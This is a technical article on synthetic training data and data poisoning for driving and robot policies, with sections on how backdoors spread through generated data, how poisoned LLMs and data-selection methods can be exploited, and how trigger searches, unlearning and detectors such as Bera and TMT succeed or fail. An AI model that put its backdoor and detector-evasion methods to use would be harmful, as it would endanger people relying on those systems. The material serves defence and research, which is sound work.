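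Simple transformations achieved about half of the improvement in rain and fog, and a third at night. They require almost no resources, so it makes sense to try them first. Generated clips also helped less as real data increased. In fog, they improved the score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips but only 2.4% with 20,000.

Adding 90,000 generated clips to the 30,000 real ones used to train a driving policy reduced the error in its predicted path from 1.307 to 1.183. Adding 20,000 real clips instead reduced it to 1.182. A smaller, targeted addition was more efficient. About 3,000 generated clips of left turns and of scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, 2% of the training set, cut the error around pedestrians and cyclists by 11% and left overall performance nearly unchanged. The policy only predicted paths for recorded clips, so the test doesn't show whether it would drive more safely.

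Longer training may account for some of the improvement. Adding a generated clip for every real one doubles the length of each pass through the data, so the model trains for longer even if the generated clips add no new information. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in five earlier driving generators in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*. Developers had typically trained a model on synthetic data and then on real data, and compared it with a model trained on real data for half as long. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training time for the real-data model, its detection score rose from 34.5 to 38.4 out of 100, above the 35.4 to 38.1 scored by models that used the earlier generators.

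This is the closest thing to an independent test of those generators, but the researchers, from Peking University and the carmaker Xiaomi, were promoting a rival method. Their method inserts 3D objects into real videos at known positions. With 420 inserted samples, it scored 36.1 after the shorter training, 1.6 points above real data alone. After the longer training, its lead fell to 0.3 points, which could be chance.

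NVIDIA's comparison with simple transformations is less open to this objection, because both methods used the same ratio of added to real clips. NVIDIA's largest claim is that an object detector trained on 1,000 human-labelled clips and 420,000 generated ones performed about as well as one trained on 9,300 human-labelled clips. However, the generated clips used the road layouts and vehicle positions from 52,000 other real recordings, so the system still depended on a great deal of real driving.

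### How added data can do harm

Altering a scene can make its label wrong. If software flips a driving image left to right, it must also reverse the steering angle and change "turn left" to "turn right". Any text on signs will still be backwards.

Changing the weather is riskier because the picture can look perfect even when the recorded actions no longer suit the road. Suppose the van, travelling at 15 metres per second on a dry road, starts braking 25 metres before a stop line. A generator then adds snow to the road but keeps the recorded braking. On packed snow that allows only 2 m/s² of deceleration, a van that started braking at the same point would cross the line at about 11 metres per second. Ren and colleagues tell their language model to keep the original actions when it changes the weather. This is fine for lane detection, but a driving policy could learn dry-road speeds for snowy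 roads.

Good picture quality doesn't guarantee that the labels fit. In *Drive&Gen*, a study supported by Waymo, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated copies of real scenes with and without giving the generator the vehicles' positions. Without the positions, the generated vehicles no longer matched the real layout, but the standard measure of video realism hardly changed. A driving planner's path error was 14% higher on the matching copies than on real video, and 49% higher when the vehicles were in the wrong places. The team proposes running the planner ten times each on a real scene and its copy, then testing whether the two sets of planned paths differ more than chance would explain. The matching copies passed in 70% of scenes, so even a good generator changed the planner's behaviour in the other 30%.

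Generators can also leave traces that the policy learns to use. If every deer in the training set is synthetic and the generator slightly blurs all its backgrounds, a detector may learn to identify deer by the blur. It would then score well on generated deer but miss real ones. Developers can prevent this by using the same generator to make ordinary scenes without deer, so that blur no longer predicts whether a deer is present. NVIDIA's filter, which rejected 3% of clips, checks for visible faults such as vanishing objects and would probably miss a uniform blur.

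Too much synthetic data can cancel the benefit. In one of NVIDIA's detection tests on Waymo's public dataset, the score rose from 0.446 to 0.459 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but fell to 0.439 with equal numbers. In the lane-detection test on the same dataset, simple transformations at equal numbers also lowered the extreme-weather score, from 0.378 to 0.369.

The improvement may also be limited to the conditions the developer simulated. A detector trained on artificial fog may learn to handle the even haze that the fog formula produces and still fail in patchy fog or snow. Developers can check for this by leaving one corruption out of training and testing on it. If adding fog and noise to the training data also improves results on real snow, the model has probably learned something general.

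### Test on real cases and keep only what helps

For the delivery van, the process might go as follows:

1. **Name the gap.** The van misses cyclists on rainy nights, and the archive has only 12 such events.
2. **Set aside real test cases.** No clip from these events, or generated variant of one, may enter the training set.
3. **Train a fair baseline.** *OpenViTac* (2026), a robotics study, uses the same real demonstrations, architecture, starting parameters and training budget with and without simulated data.
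4. **Add data in several amounts.** The developer might try one added clip for every ten real ones, then one for every two, then equal numbers.
5. **Compare every cell of the coverage table.** Better results for cyclists at night may come with false alarms on clear days.
6. **Keep the smallest addition that clearly helps.** If none does, discard them all.

Step 2 is often the hardest. To tell reliably whether detection has improved from 80% to 90%, the developer would need about 200 real events for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models are tested on the same ones, but the van has only 12. Generated clips can make up for a shortage of training examples, but testing on them would only show that the detector works on generated cyclists. To find out whether the generated data helped, the developer may therefore have to stage cyclists on a closed track in the rain or keep the fleet recording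 through the winter.

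## Combine cleaning and augmentation without one undoing the other

Screening removes the same unusual clips that augmentation is meant to multiply. Suppose the van's archive of 100,000 clips contains the 12 genuine clips of cyclists on rainy nights and three poisoned ones in which the van speeds up beside the cyclist. All 15 differ from everything else in the archive, so a distance-based screen gives them all high scores. A strict cut-off deletes all 15 and leaves the van with no examples of cyclists on rainy nights. A lenient cut-off keeps them, and if the developer then generates 20 variants of each, the three poisoned clips become 63.

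A nearest-neighbour check that runs after augmentation also misses the original three, because the variants give every poisoned clip close neighbours. Oversampling, as in the sofa example, can do similar harm without adding any files to inspect.

### Tell rare scenes from poisoned ones

A model can learn poisoned images faster than difficult clean ones. A trigger that always goes with the same label is an easy rule, while a cyclist half hidden by rain can stay difficult for many rounds of training. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) scores images by the model's accumulated uncertainty about them and uses these scores to pick a small, informative training set. The paper also tested an attacker who knows how images are scored. This attacker poisons the most uncertain half of the images, then repeatedly restores those with the lowest scores until only the intended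 number remain poisoned. The remaining poisoned images still scored far below informative clean ones.

Images with random wrong labels also stay difficult, so the score could still let them through. The attack tests used an image classifier, so it is unclear whether the method works on driving clips.

The coverage table's count of contributors also helps in judging whether clips were planted. If six vans recorded the 12 cyclists, one outsider is unlikely to have planted them all, but three similar clips from one account deserve a closer look.

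### A generator that learned from damaged shapes

In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (July 2026), Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues tested whether generating new data dilutes poison or spreads it. They used point clouds, which are sets of points in space like those a lidar returns. Their 3,000 training shapes, half in a target class and half in a second class, came from ModelNet, a public collection of computer-drawn objects. To poison a target-class shape, they deleted half its points at random and left its label unchanged.

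They then trained a classifier in two ways. In the first, it trained directly on these shapes. In the second, they trained a generative network called 3D-GAN on the target-class shapes, including the poisoned ones, and replaced that whole class with generated shapes. Both training sets were the same size. The table shows how many more target-class shapes the classifier missed because of the poison, as a share of all 600 test shapes and averaged over five runs:

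| Poisoning rate | Trained directly | Trained on generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Poisoning at 10% did slightly more harm through the generator than poisoning at 40% did directly. The percentages understate the damage because only 300 of the test shapes belonged to the target class. The 17.6% corresponds to about 106 extra misses, or 35% of those 300 shapes.

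Lazrag and colleagues conclude that generation amplified the poison by reinforcing features that clean and poisoned shapes share. Alternatively, the generator may have blended clean and poisoned shapes, so that every shape it produced was slightly damaged, while the directly trained classifier still had many intact shapes to learn from. The researchers report the classifier's errors but not how many generated shapes were damaged, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

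This is weak evidence about cars. The experiment had two object classes, no road scenes, crude poison, no backdoor and one generator from 2016. Developers also usually add generated examples to real ones instead of replacing a whole class, which would probably reduce the effect. The researchers also estimate that 40% poisoning would have a 13% impact on a vehicle's decision-making with generation and 4% without. Those figures aren't measurements of driving. They come from a model in which the researchers weighted the links between vehicle functions by hand.

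### Transformations that repaired a sign classifier

Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that augmentation removed most of the harm from a different kind of poison. Their attack adds a faint pattern to every training image, using the same pattern for all signs of one class. It chooses the pattern δ by solving

min over θ, min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y )

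The attack uses the change that most reduces the model's error, whereas adversarial training uses the one that most increases it. This change adds a pattern that is enough on its own to predict the label, so the network learns the pattern and never properly learns to recognize the sign.

On a German dataset with 31,367 training images, the attack changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and cut accuracy on clean signs from 99.90% to 10.6%. The researchers then trained on transformed copies of the poisoned images, adding one type of copy at a time until accuracy on a clean set was high enough. Together, copies in greyscale, with altered brightness and hue, and with inverted colours restored accuracy to 96.05%, compared with 91.52% for adversarial training. Against a weaker attack that changed values by at most 4, greyscale copies alone restored accuracy to 99.86%.

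A greyscale image combines the three colour values of each pixel into one, usually as

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

If the pattern adds 4 to red, subtracts 3 from green and adds 4 to blue, the grey value changes by only about −0.1. The sign's outline survives because it involves much larger differences in brightness. The method also left the original images out of training. Ordinary augmentation keeps them, so the network could still learn the pattern from them.

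The attack worked only when every training image was poisoned, which is unrealistic. With 95% poisoned, an undefended network was still more than 90% accurate, so a developer with about 1,600 trusted images among the 31,367 would have avoided most of the damage without any defense. The repair method also needs a clean test set, and the researchers used the same set to decide when to stop and to report the final accuracy, which may slightly overstate it.

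Hapuarachchi and colleagues also built a detector that distinguished poisoned images from clean ones with over 99% accuracy, even for the weakest pattern. But they trained it on thousands of images poisoned by the same attack, so the result doesn't show that it would find a sticker or an attack it hadn't trained on.

### When augmentation removes poison and when it copies it

The augmentations in the two studies preserve different things. Greyscale discards colour patterns but keeps shapes, so it would probably turn the yellow square from the *BadNets* experiment into a pale grey one, which a network could still learn as a trigger. A generator learns whatever structure recurs in its training data, and its objective does not distinguish a shape with half its points missing from an intact one.

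Rewriting text also removes some poison and leaves some in place. Graf and colleagues tested this with software that rewrites documents to make synthetic training data. The rewriting removed unnatural strings of words, but about two-thirds of the poisoned claims kept their meaning.

Earlier studies offer only limited evidence that augmentation cleans data. According to Lazrag and colleagues, one study used augmentation against backdoors but tested only one kind of manipulation, with at most 20% of the data poisoned. Another suppressed the type of attack used in the traffic-sign experiment, but it checked the data before augmenting them. A third found that augmentation can make a model more robust to adversarial inputs, which is a different problem from poisoned training data.

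A generator can reproduce poison that is common in its training data, as damaged shapes are at a 40% poisoning rate. This weakens another argument some researchers make, that generators reproduce the most common features, which are harmless by definition. A generator that does drop rare poison will probably drop rare cyclists as well, which defeats the purpose of augmentation.

### Poison that passes through synthetic data

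The clearest measurements of how poison spreads through generated data come from language models. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned models and then used them to write training data for other models. The attacks worked well on the first models, but fewer than 0.1% of the samples those models generated contained poison. A poisoned model produces poison mostly when a question touches the attacker's topic, and at most 0.24% of the questions in the large public collections they checked did. Raising the poisoning rate doesn't help an attacker who can't choose the questions.

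The researchers then designed an attack that hides the poison inside answers on ordinary topics. This version did spread, and it succeeded about as often on the second model as on the first.

Developers who generate data to fill gaps may lose some of the natural protection that Liang and colleagues found, because they request a narrow range of scenes. The van's developer would repeatedly request cyclists on rainy nights, and an attacker who guessed this could poison data on that subject.

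*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned a driving world model, which predicts the next frames of a video. In 5% of its training clips, a delivery rider in yellow approached the car in the first four frames and was missing from the next four. The model learned to leave such riders out of its predictions. The researchers then trained a planner on clean driving paths, using the world model's internal features as input. In 86.2% of tests with the yellow rider, the world model erased the rider and the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped. With a clean world model, this happened in 12.5%.

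Checking image quality wouldn't have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean one on a standard measure of realism. Comparing the camera images with lidar data might have exposed the poisoned training clips, since the researchers added the rider only to the camera images. The poison reached the planner through the model's internal features, not through generated training clips, and the planner never controlled a car. Shuai and colleagues tested only one system and one trigger.

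Other experiments examine only the generator. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack that changes which features occur together in generated images. A similar attack on driving data might make generated cyclists appear mostly in daylight. A coverage table of the generated clips would show this if it counted cyclists and lighting together. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned an image generator that follows outlines, much as some driving generators follow road layouts. When they poisoned 1% of about 1,000 training pairs, the trigger produced the attacker's image in 64% to 98% of tests.

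*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, argues that one poisoned world model could produce many poisoned training runs for robots. This is plausible, but none of these studies traced poisoned data from a recorded drive, through generated clips, to a driving policy.

### Selection methods that pick out poison

Many selection methods select examples that are difficult for the current model. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) notes that attackers can exploit this by making poisoned examples difficult. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021), a selection algorithm chose planted examples almost exclusively, and accuracy fell from 86% to 34%.

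In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned poisoned photographs to make the current model as uncertain as possible about them. Selecting, in stages, the 10% of the pool that the model was least certain about picked up 89.4% of the poisoned photographs, versus 8.6% under random selection. The poison's share therefore rose from 0.5% of the pool to about 4.5% of the selected data. The trigger then worked in 43.7% of tests, versus 16.4% after random selection.

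Timing probably explains the apparent conflict with the finding that poisoned images have low cumulative uncertainty. Zhi and colleagues maximised the model's uncertainty before it had trained on the trigger. Their attack also needed a copy of the current model. When they tuned the photographs on a different model, selection picked up no more poison than random choice did. Developers who mine fleet logs by model disagreement therefore have a good reason to keep those models private.

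Scoring data for quality doesn't solve the problem. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, tested six methods that select text for training language models. Their attacker writes several versions of each harmful record, scores them with a copy of the selection method and submits the best. The researchers measured the result as

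E = poisoned share of the selected data / poisoned share of the pool

One method, which kept the top 15% of records, reached E = 6.67 for examples of insecure code. That is the highest possible value when keeping 15% of records (1/0.15), so the method kept every poisoned record. Because 9% to 10% of the pool was poisoned, poison made up at least 60% of the selected data. The trained model wrote insecure code in 56 of 90 tests. In another experiment, with 1% of the pool poisoned, E was 10.78.

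A second method selected none of the insecure code but raised the share of another kind of poison about sixfold, so no single method was safe against every kind. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) also found that quality filters remove some harmful text, but the high-scoring data they keep can still make a model less safe.

Ren and colleagues propose ranking the data with two dissimilar methods and judging each record by its worse rank. A record that ranks in the top 2% by one method and the top 60% by the other counts as top 60%. This removed all the insecure code and cut E for false facts from 3.59 to 0.67. It kept 89.5% to 96.2% of the valuable clean records, while switching entirely to the stricter method kept only 51% to 60%. The defense also worked when the attacker knew both methods, although that attacker could only choose among versions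 already written.

They also check whether any supplier's data are selected more often than chance would explain. If the developer keeps 1,500 of 10,000 clips, a supplier that contributed 200 should have about 30 selected, and almost always between 15 and 45. A count of 120 would call for an investigation. However, an honest supplier from a snowy region could reach 120 when the developer is looking for snow. The check also caught fewer than half of attacks spread over six suppliers.

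These selection tests all used text, photographs or audio, but methods for selecting robot data may have the same weakness. CUPID, for example, could give a high score to a demonstration that teaches the task well except when a trigger appears.

### A working order

The following order is meant to keep rare scenes in the data without multiplying poison:

| Step | Reason for doing it at this point | Evidence |
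|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the source and hashes | Later checks are of little use if someone can still swap the files | Well tested for changed files, but can't detect poison in the original recording |
| 2. Screen the original clips | Generated variants would make poisoned clips look less isolated | Screening tested mainly on photographs; its place in the order is judgement |
| 3. Review rare clips by hand | Software confuses rare clips with poisoned ones, and the next step will multiply them | Judgement |
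| 4. Augment only cleared clips | A generator may reproduce poison | Lazrag and colleagues support this for simple shapes |
| 5. Screen the generated clips | The generator itself may be poisoned | Shuai and colleagues show the risk, but no screen for poison in generated driving clips has been tested here |
| 6. Record each clip's parents | The developer can then find every copy of a bad clip | Tested in ordinary robot work, not after an attack |

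The overall order of the steps is a judgement call, because none of these studies ran the same poisoned data through them in two different orders. A developer could compare the orders with little effort by planting harmless test poison in a copy of the archive and measuring how much survives when screening comes before augmentation and when it comes after.

If the developer also selects clips by a score, it makes sense to do this between steps 2 and 3, so that reviewers see the selected clips. The clips that the developer plans to multiply most need the most careful review. The van's 15 rainy-night clips last 20 seconds each, so watching them all takes five minutes, and two people can easily check each one against the lidar and the steering log. If they can't explain a clip, they can leave it in quarantine and stage a replacement on a closed track, so that the training data still includes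 an example of the condition without the suspect clip.

Step 4 applies to the generator's own training data as well as to the clips it alters. Developers who buy a generator can't check that data, so they have to treat its maker as another supplier. In step 5, software can compare each generated clip with its parent to see whether a cyclist has disappeared. A neighbour check should ignore other variants of the same parent, for the same reason it ignores frames from the same episode.

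The record in step 6 should give the parent clip's hash, the generator's version, the text prompt and the random seed. If the developer later finds that one cyclist clip was poisoned, they can use the record to find its 20 variants. But if the generator also trained on that clip, everything it produced is suspect, so the record must also identify the generator's training set.

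## Test the trained system and repair it if poison is found

Screening may leave a few poisoned clips in the training set, so developers also have to test the finished policy. Counting successes on ordinary tasks is a poor test for backdoors. *TrustVLA* tested two attacks on a VLA across four groups of simulated tasks. The poisoned policies completed 92.6% to 98.6% of their runs without the trigger, but none with it, in 500 runs per group.

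Attackers aim for this pattern because a policy that dropped parts at random would fail its acceptance test, and they would never get to use the trigger.

### Test for different faults

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out places and contributors | Memorised scenes, one operator's habits | Triggers that the test recordings don't contain |
| Rare-condition sets | Gaps such as cyclists on rainy nights | Conditions nobody listed |
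| Corrupted inputs | Reliance on one sensor or on clean images | Most backdoors |
| Closed-loop runs | Small errors that build up | Events too rare to occur in a few hundred runs |
| Trigger search | Backdoors with simple triggers | Triggers outside the search |
| Planted-example drill | Weak points in the team's own checks | Kinds of poison the team didn't plant |

For the first test, the developer keeps every recording from a few places and a few contributors out of training. These recordings need as much checking as the training data, because if one is poisoned, the test counts the action the attacker wants as correct.

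Holding out a contributor's data can also expose poison. The developer trains one policy with the contributor's recordings and another without them, then runs both on those recordings. If the contributor planted a backdoor, the recordings contain its trigger, and only the first policy should reproduce the bad action. The policies will also act differently where the contributor supplied the only examples of a rare scene, so someone has to review each difference.

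Corrupting inputs tests robustness but does little to expose or disable backdoors. In the *TrustVLA* experiments, both attacks still worked every time after the researchers heavily compressed the images or added noise.

In a closed-loop run, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, as they do in real use. Real runs are slow, so teams usually do most runs in a simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a method of this kind that reduced the number of real runs needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agreed closely, but not at all when they were unrelated.

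### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
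| 300 | 1.0% |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that gives this formula, adds that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs of each policy. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that claiming a failure rate below 5% takes 45 runs without a failure at 90% confidence and 59 at 95% confidence.

To claim a failure rate below 1%, the team needs 299 runs with no failures or 473 with one. It can't drop the failed run and keep counting. If the team fixes the policy after a failure, the count restarts from zero because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

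The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a setup or an operator. For claims about new objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects instead of runs. An arm that picks up ten new objects 30 times each without failing has 300 successes, but it has been tested on only ten objects. It could still fail on up to 26% of new objects.

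### Why more runs don't rule out a backdoor

These limits apply only to conditions like the ones in the test. After 300 perfect runs on ordinary roads, the van probably fails on fewer than 1% of such runs, but it could still fail every time it sees the trigger.

If the trigger is a sticker found on one road sign in 10,000, a test on 300 random signs has a 3% chance of including it. If the trigger is an object that only the attacker owns, random tests will never include it. The team therefore has to search for triggers deliberately.

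For images, software can look for a small patch δ that changes the policy's actions as much as possible across N recorded scenes:

max over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ + δ) − π(oᵢ)‖

Patches like this can also be found for an unpoisoned policy, since evasion attacks depend on them. The developer therefore needs a second policy, trained on trusted data, to measure how strong a patch can be without a backdoor.

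Single trigger words are easier to find, because the developer can try every word in the training instructions. At about 0.1 seconds per prediction, roughly the speed of the policy in the *TrustVLA* tests, trying 1,000 words on 50 scenes takes an hour and a half. Trying every pair of words would take a month on the same machine.

On the smolVLA arm, this search would probably have found the backdoor planted with three poisoned episodes but missed the one planted with a single episode, which barely changed the predicted joint angles. Unfamiliar words also disturbed the unpoisoned copy, so the developer should compare each word's effect with the effects of a few harmless nonsense words.

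Trigger search has had limited success on robots. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two published methods that reconstruct a trigger and use it to remove the backdoor. The attacks worked in 90% to 97% of triggered runs before the attempted repair and in 47% to 93% afterwards.

### Plant harmless examples as a drill

A data team can test its own checks much as many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. One engineer adds marked episodes to a copy of the week's uploads without telling the people who screen and review the data. Each added episode pairs a marker, such as an orange mug on the table, with a harmless action, such as a one-second pause. The engineer keeps a list of the added files' hashes so the team can remove all those files afterwards.

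The copy goes through every normal check, and the team trains a test policy on whatever gets through. With 20 planted episodes, the result might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Stage | Planted episodes stopped |
|---|---|
| Import and physics checks | 4 |
| Automatic screening | 9 |
| Human review | 5 |
| None: reached training | 2 |

Even after catching 18 of the 20 poisoned episodes, the team has to run the test policy with the mug in view. If the arm pauses, the two missed episodes were enough to plant a backdoor, and a 90% catch rate is too low for a dataset of this size.

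Even if the checks had caught all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Twenty versions of the mug trick also test only one trick, so the engineer should plant trigger words, unusual starting positions and small changes spread over a whole episode. Some of these planted examples should come from a new account and some from a long-standing contributor, because reviewers may trust the long-standing contributor more. The test policy must never go onto a working machine.

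The drill can continue after training. The engineer gives the response team one planted file and measures how long the team takes to find the other 19 and every policy trained on them.

### What to do when poison turns up

The first sign might be an odd clip that a reviewer notices, a warning from a supplier, or a robot that misbehaves near one particular object. The team can then work through these steps:

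1. Stop training runs and software updates, and save the data, the policy and the machines' logs as evidence.
2. Decide whether machines in use should stop, work under tighter limits or go back to an earlier version.
3. Trace everything descended from the suspect recordings, including generated variants, labels that a model produced from them, and policies trained on any of these.
4. Remove all of it from the training data.
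5. Retrain from a version that predates the first suspect recording.
6. Repeat the whole set of tests, and add the trigger if the team has found it.

Step 2 involves a trade-off because an earlier version may lack a fix for another danger. Step 3 is quick if the team has kept lineage records, but may be impossible without them.

Suppose an account that uploaded three poisoned cyclist clips joined in April. The van's versions might look like this:

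| Version | Starting point | Suspect clips in its training data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (March) | Pretrained model | None | Restart from here |
| 13 (May) | Version 12 | 3 clips and 60 generated variants | Withdraw |
| 14 (July) | Version 13 | None | Withdraw |

Version 14 is easy to overlook because its own training data are clean, but its training started from version 13's parameters, so it may have inherited the backdoor. If the poison came with the pretrained model, version 12 is suspect too, and the team needs a different pretrained model.

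In step 4, it is usually safer to remove everything the account uploaded and anything derived from it. Schoepf (2024) notes in *Potion* that retraining from scratch fails if unidentified poison remains in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. Removing a whole account also discards genuine clips, perhaps including rare ones that the team will have to record again.

### Cheaper repairs are less reliable

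Retraining a large VLA is expensive, so developers may want to repair the poisoned one instead. The results vary widely:

| Repair | Cost | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the suspect data | Highest | Removes what those data taught, but fails if other poison remains |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Usually a small part of full training | Attack success of 8% to 95% afterwards in simulation, depending on the attack |
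| Unlearning | Sometimes about a thousandth of retraining | Depends heavily on the method and attack, tested mainly on photographs |
| Reset the most altered parts of the network | Low, but needs a clean original | 60% to 100% of the attack's effect remained on average |
| Prune suspicious units | Low | Ordinary skill collapsed |
| Train on matched scenes with and without the trigger | Moderate, but needs the trigger | 92% to 96% task success with the trigger, in simulation |

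Fine-tuning on clean data works against some backdoors but barely affects others. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one of their poisoned policies for 5,000 steps, and the robot still did the attacker's task in 73.4% of triggered runs, down from 86.4%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop probably came from the robot becoming less capable overall. Clean examples never show the trigger, so they don't directly correct the policy's response to it.

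Attackers can also build backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared one such backdoor with three earlier attacks, measuring success as the share of normal task success lost when the trigger is present. After fine-tuning on clean data, the earlier attacks had average success rates of 7.8% to 31.7% in simulation, while the new one had 95.3%. On a real Franka arm, one of the earlier attacks reached 36.6% and the new one 79.8%. The attackers controlled the pretrained model before users received it, which is far more access than a contributor of recordings has. A developer who finds a backdoor doesn't know whether it was built to survive fine-tuning.

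Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples without full retraining. Ideally, the resulting model matches one retrained without those examples (*Delta-Influence*, 2024). *Hard to Forget* (2021) cites an approximate method about 1,000 times faster than retraining, but shows that an attacker can craft poisoned data to slow unlearning.

In *MUBox* (2025), two unlearning methods kept a photograph classifier accurate on clean images, but it still gave nearly all the poisoned images their wrong labels. With a third method, the classifier lost accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. These tests assumed that the owner had already found all the poison. Schoepf reports that when the owner has found only some of it, established methods fail, except for one that had limited success.

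In vision-language-action (VLA) models, removing a visual trigger may leave the harmful action in the part of the policy that produces movements, according to *VLA-Forget* (2026).

Direct repair changes the network without retraining it. *TrustVLA* reset the 20% of modules that differed most from the clean original. On average, this left 99.9% of one attack's effect and 60.1% of the other's. Pruning was worse. In the one complete test of it, the robot failed all 500 ordinary runs.

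### A test on two factory arms

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, a workshop paper from September 2026, tested an attack and two defenses on commercial hardware, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The researchers changed five demonstrations, a tenth of the set, so that the arm would drop a part while lifting it if a certain object lay in view. The objects were things commonly found in a workshop. Each count below is out of ten runs:

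| Arm and task | Task completed without the trigger | Attack succeeded with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws | 8 | 9 |
| FANUC, boxing parts | 10 | 9 |
| xArm, sorting screws | 10 | 10 |
| xArm, boxing parts | 9 | 8 |

The attack clearly worked, but ten runs are too few to show which arm or task is more vulnerable. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), another robotics paper, lists the 95% interval for every possible number of successes in ten runs. Eight successes are compatible with a true rate of 49% to 94%, and ten with 72% to 100%.

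The researchers then compared repairs on the screw-sorting task, testing each in five runs with the trigger present. After fine-tuning on three different amounts of clean data, the attack still succeeded in four, four and three of the five runs, and the robot never completed its real task.

The other defense altered the policy's input images and left the policy unchanged. The software used clean recordings to mark the parts of the image that mattered to the task. It then searched the rest of the image for regions the policy attended to, and masked them before the policy chose an action. The attack succeeded in one run of five.

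If the two defenses were equally good, a gap as large as four attacks to one would appear by chance about one time in five. Task completion is better evidence, because the robot completed its task in all five masked runs and in none after fine-tuning, a gap that would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The masked results are a little odd, because one attack and five completed tasks add up to six outcomes in five runs. Perhaps the arm dropped a screw once, picked it up and finished, or the two counts came from separate runs.

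Masking also relies on the trigger being outside the task area. An attacker who knew this could put a mark on the screw or the arm. The researchers acknowledge this problem but didn't test it. They expect such marks to be less reliable triggers, since the moving arm often hides them from the camera.

### Erase the trigger while the robot works

Bera, the defense that Li, Fu and colleagues propose, can search the whole image, including the objects the robot handles. It works in four steps:

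1. Record successful clean runs, and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features of their image patches.
2. During use, score each new patch with features b by its distance from that normal range.
3. Keep the high-scoring patches that also draw unusual attention in the network's later layers.
4. Blank those patches, let a second network fill them in from their surroundings, and give the policy the restored image.

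The score in step 2 is

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

It resembles ordinary distance, except that a difference counts for less in directions where clean patches already vary a lot.

The team tested Bera in February 2026 on two VLAs and four real tasks, including gripping a can and shaking hands, with 30 runs for each combination. Bera reduced attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%, while ordinary performance fell by at most one run in 30. On one of the VLAs, the robot with Bera performed the correct action in 74% of triggered runs, compared with 34% for the best of six other methods. In most of the remaining runs, it failed without doing what the attacker wanted.

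The team tested Bera mainly against an easy trigger, a checkerboard that filled 10% of the camera's view, with 30% of the training data poisoned. Bera did less well against a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. The team didn't test an attacker who knew how Bera worked. Since Bera changes only images, it can't stop a trigger word or a trigger based on the arm's starting position.

Filling in part of an image could be dangerous on a road. A traffic cone can be both a trigger and a real obstacle, so software that erased it might prevent the wrong turn but let the van drive into the cone.

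### Raise an alarm instead

*TMT* (October 2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm without changing the image. The detector has two parts, both trained on runs without a trigger. The first checks whether the representations entering the VLA's main network look normal, given the previous decision. The second predicts how those representations should change from one layer to the next and measures the prediction error. Either part can raise the alarm.

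The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven new ones. They also ran TrustVLA's detector, which looks for unusual patterns of uncertainty inside the network. Each cell gives the share of triggered runs detected, followed by the share of ordinary runs that set off a false alarm:

| Attack | TMT | TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| White patch makes the robot fail | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
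| Object makes the robot do another task | 83.4% / 8.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% |
| Word and red dot open the gripper | 73.6% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

In its developers' own tests, TrustVLA had detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs of white-patch attacks with no false alarms, but those results evidently didn't carry over to other attacks. TMT could have the same weakness against attacks its developers haven't tried.

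TMT's second part monitors the change between one pair of layers, but it also can't start until the first part has detected an attack on a familiar task, because the software chooses the pair only then. On new tasks, the first part alone detected only 0.6% of the runs with the redirecting object and 15.2% of those with the gripper trigger, so TMT will probably miss the first attack if it happens on an unfamiliar task.

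Even a correct alarm can come too late. For the gripper trigger, the average delay was 5.7 policy decisions, and the robot may already have dropped the part by then.

In 30 runs on each of two new tasks with a real robot arm, TMT detected every attack and raised no false alarms. A much simpler detector that used only the robot's own state did equally well, so this test was probably too easy to show much. The test also included at most 60 ordinary runs, so the false-alarm rate could still be about 5%.

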